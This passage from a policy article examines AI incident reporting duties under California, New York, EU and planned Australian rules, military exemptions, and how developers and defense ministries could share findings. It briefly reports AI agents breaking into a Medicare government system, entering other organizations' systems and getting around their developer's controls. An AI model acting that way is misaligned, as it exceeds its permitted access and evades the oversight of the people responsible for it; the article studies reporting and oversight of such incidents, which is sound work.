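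The incidents so far are better evidence about the organizations involved. Google and OpenAI supply models to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, and they would have to investigate if one of their models gave bad advice. OpenAI's record suggests that it can explain a failure in detail once it investigates, but may overlook early signs and be late to notify the people affected.

The Medicare case also resembles an adviser's ordinary work, because the agent was looking up figures to answer a question. If the agent had given an official a summary of medical spending, the numbers might have been accurate, but they would not have shown that the agent had broken into a government system to get them. To catch this, a reviewer would have to check the agent's actions as well as its summary.

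### Who must report what

California, New York and the European Union have all written reporting duties for developers, but the duties concentrate on severe harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority. The term covers:

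- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- death or injury caused by stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or by loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

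Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare entry would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case because the models got around their developer's controls. But lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived anyone and how much the catastrophic risk had grown.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act's voluntary code of practice suggests specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

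A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If the deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August under California's 15-day rule, or by 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule. It wrote on 10 September. Neither deadline starts before the developer discovers the incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A company that rarely reads its records can easily meet such a deadline, which is a good reason to combine reporting duties with a duty to monitor.

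Australia had no such duty. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce one in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties. Its review recommended considering a duty to report "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents by agents. This could cover cases without serious harm, which California's definition mostly leaves out.

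Two of the Australian recommendations are also in tension. Under one, the government would explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses. The other would create a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Australia would need a clear boundary between protection and prosecution, as American aviation has, because an engineer who doesn't know whether a report will protect the company or help convict it has a reason to wait for legal advice before filing it.

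Public databases cannot replace these duties. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare entry under 18 June, the date in the United States, but it relies on published reports, so no one could have learned of the entry from it before September.

### Military exemptions

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a contractor runs them. A general-purpose model that its maker also sells to the public remains subject to the act. It is therefore unclear whether the maker must report a serious incident in a ministry's own system, even if the ministry tells the maker about it.

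California's law excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could use its purchase terms to keep some incidents from being reported to the state. For a model advising a command post, however, the laws' definitions of an incident matter more than these exemptions. If the model's assessment wrongly led a general to raise the alert level and nobody died, the incident would probably not meet the definition. The laws also place the duty to report on developers, who may never hear of such an incident.

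### Reporting inside defense ministries

Armed forces have their own reporting systems. Pentagon contractors that handle protected information must report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours. The US military also has code words for reporting accidents with nuclear weapons, and used "Bent Spear" for the missiles mistakenly loaded onto a bomber in 2007. Neither system is designed to catch a computer's wrong answer when the computer hasn't been attacked and the answer hasn't been corrupted in transit.

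Military aviation offers a better model. After a serious accident, the US Air Force can run two investigations. A safety board may promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak openly, and the Air Force does not use their privileged statements to discipline them. An accident board gathers its own evidence for a report that the Air Force can publish. NORAD published no equivalent report after the November 1979 alarm.

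A ministry that copied this arrangement would still need to decide what counts as an incident. If it waited for an adviser's error to affect an order, it would miss most of the useful cases. An officer who notices a made-up troop movement in a summary and deletes the sentence has caught a near miss. A short report would take little effort, and the ministry might learn from fifty of them that one model version regularly makes the same mistake.

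Lessons about AI agents have begun to reach one defense organization. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency in the country's defense portfolio, named "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as new threats in its annual report in October, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The directorate had also taken part in the Medicare review. These lessons concern attacks on government computers, however, not errors in what an adviser tells a minister.

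### What developers and classified users could tell each other

A developer can share most of what it learns with a user that does classified work, because the user holds the secret information. The developer could warn the user that a model version tends to treat real events as exercises, supply the test that revealed this, and identify the version that fixes it. The user could then run the test on its own network, with its own instructions and documents, without having to tell the developer the result.

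The notice has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in a public inbox for a day and a half, a delay that would be unacceptable for a military command during a crisis. A contract could name an officer with the authority to withdraw a model and require the developer to contact that person directly.

A military command cannot give an AI developer a secret cable that the developer's model misread, but it may be able to pass on the pattern of the mistake. If the model mistook a planned exercise for a mobilization, an analyst could write a similar report about two imaginary countries, check that the model makes the same error, and send the developer that report with the model's version number. This would not work for every failure, since the error might depend on a detail that the analyst has to remove. A security officer would also have to review the imaginary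 report, because it might still reveal what the command was worried about.

Outside investigators with security clearances could review incidents whose details can't be disguised. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts from the public to protect the organizations whose systems its models had entered, but planned to give METR access to every transcript. A ministry could similarly let a few cleared investigators read everything and tell developers only what they need to fix. The investigators could also compare several commands and several companies' models, which no single developer or command can do.
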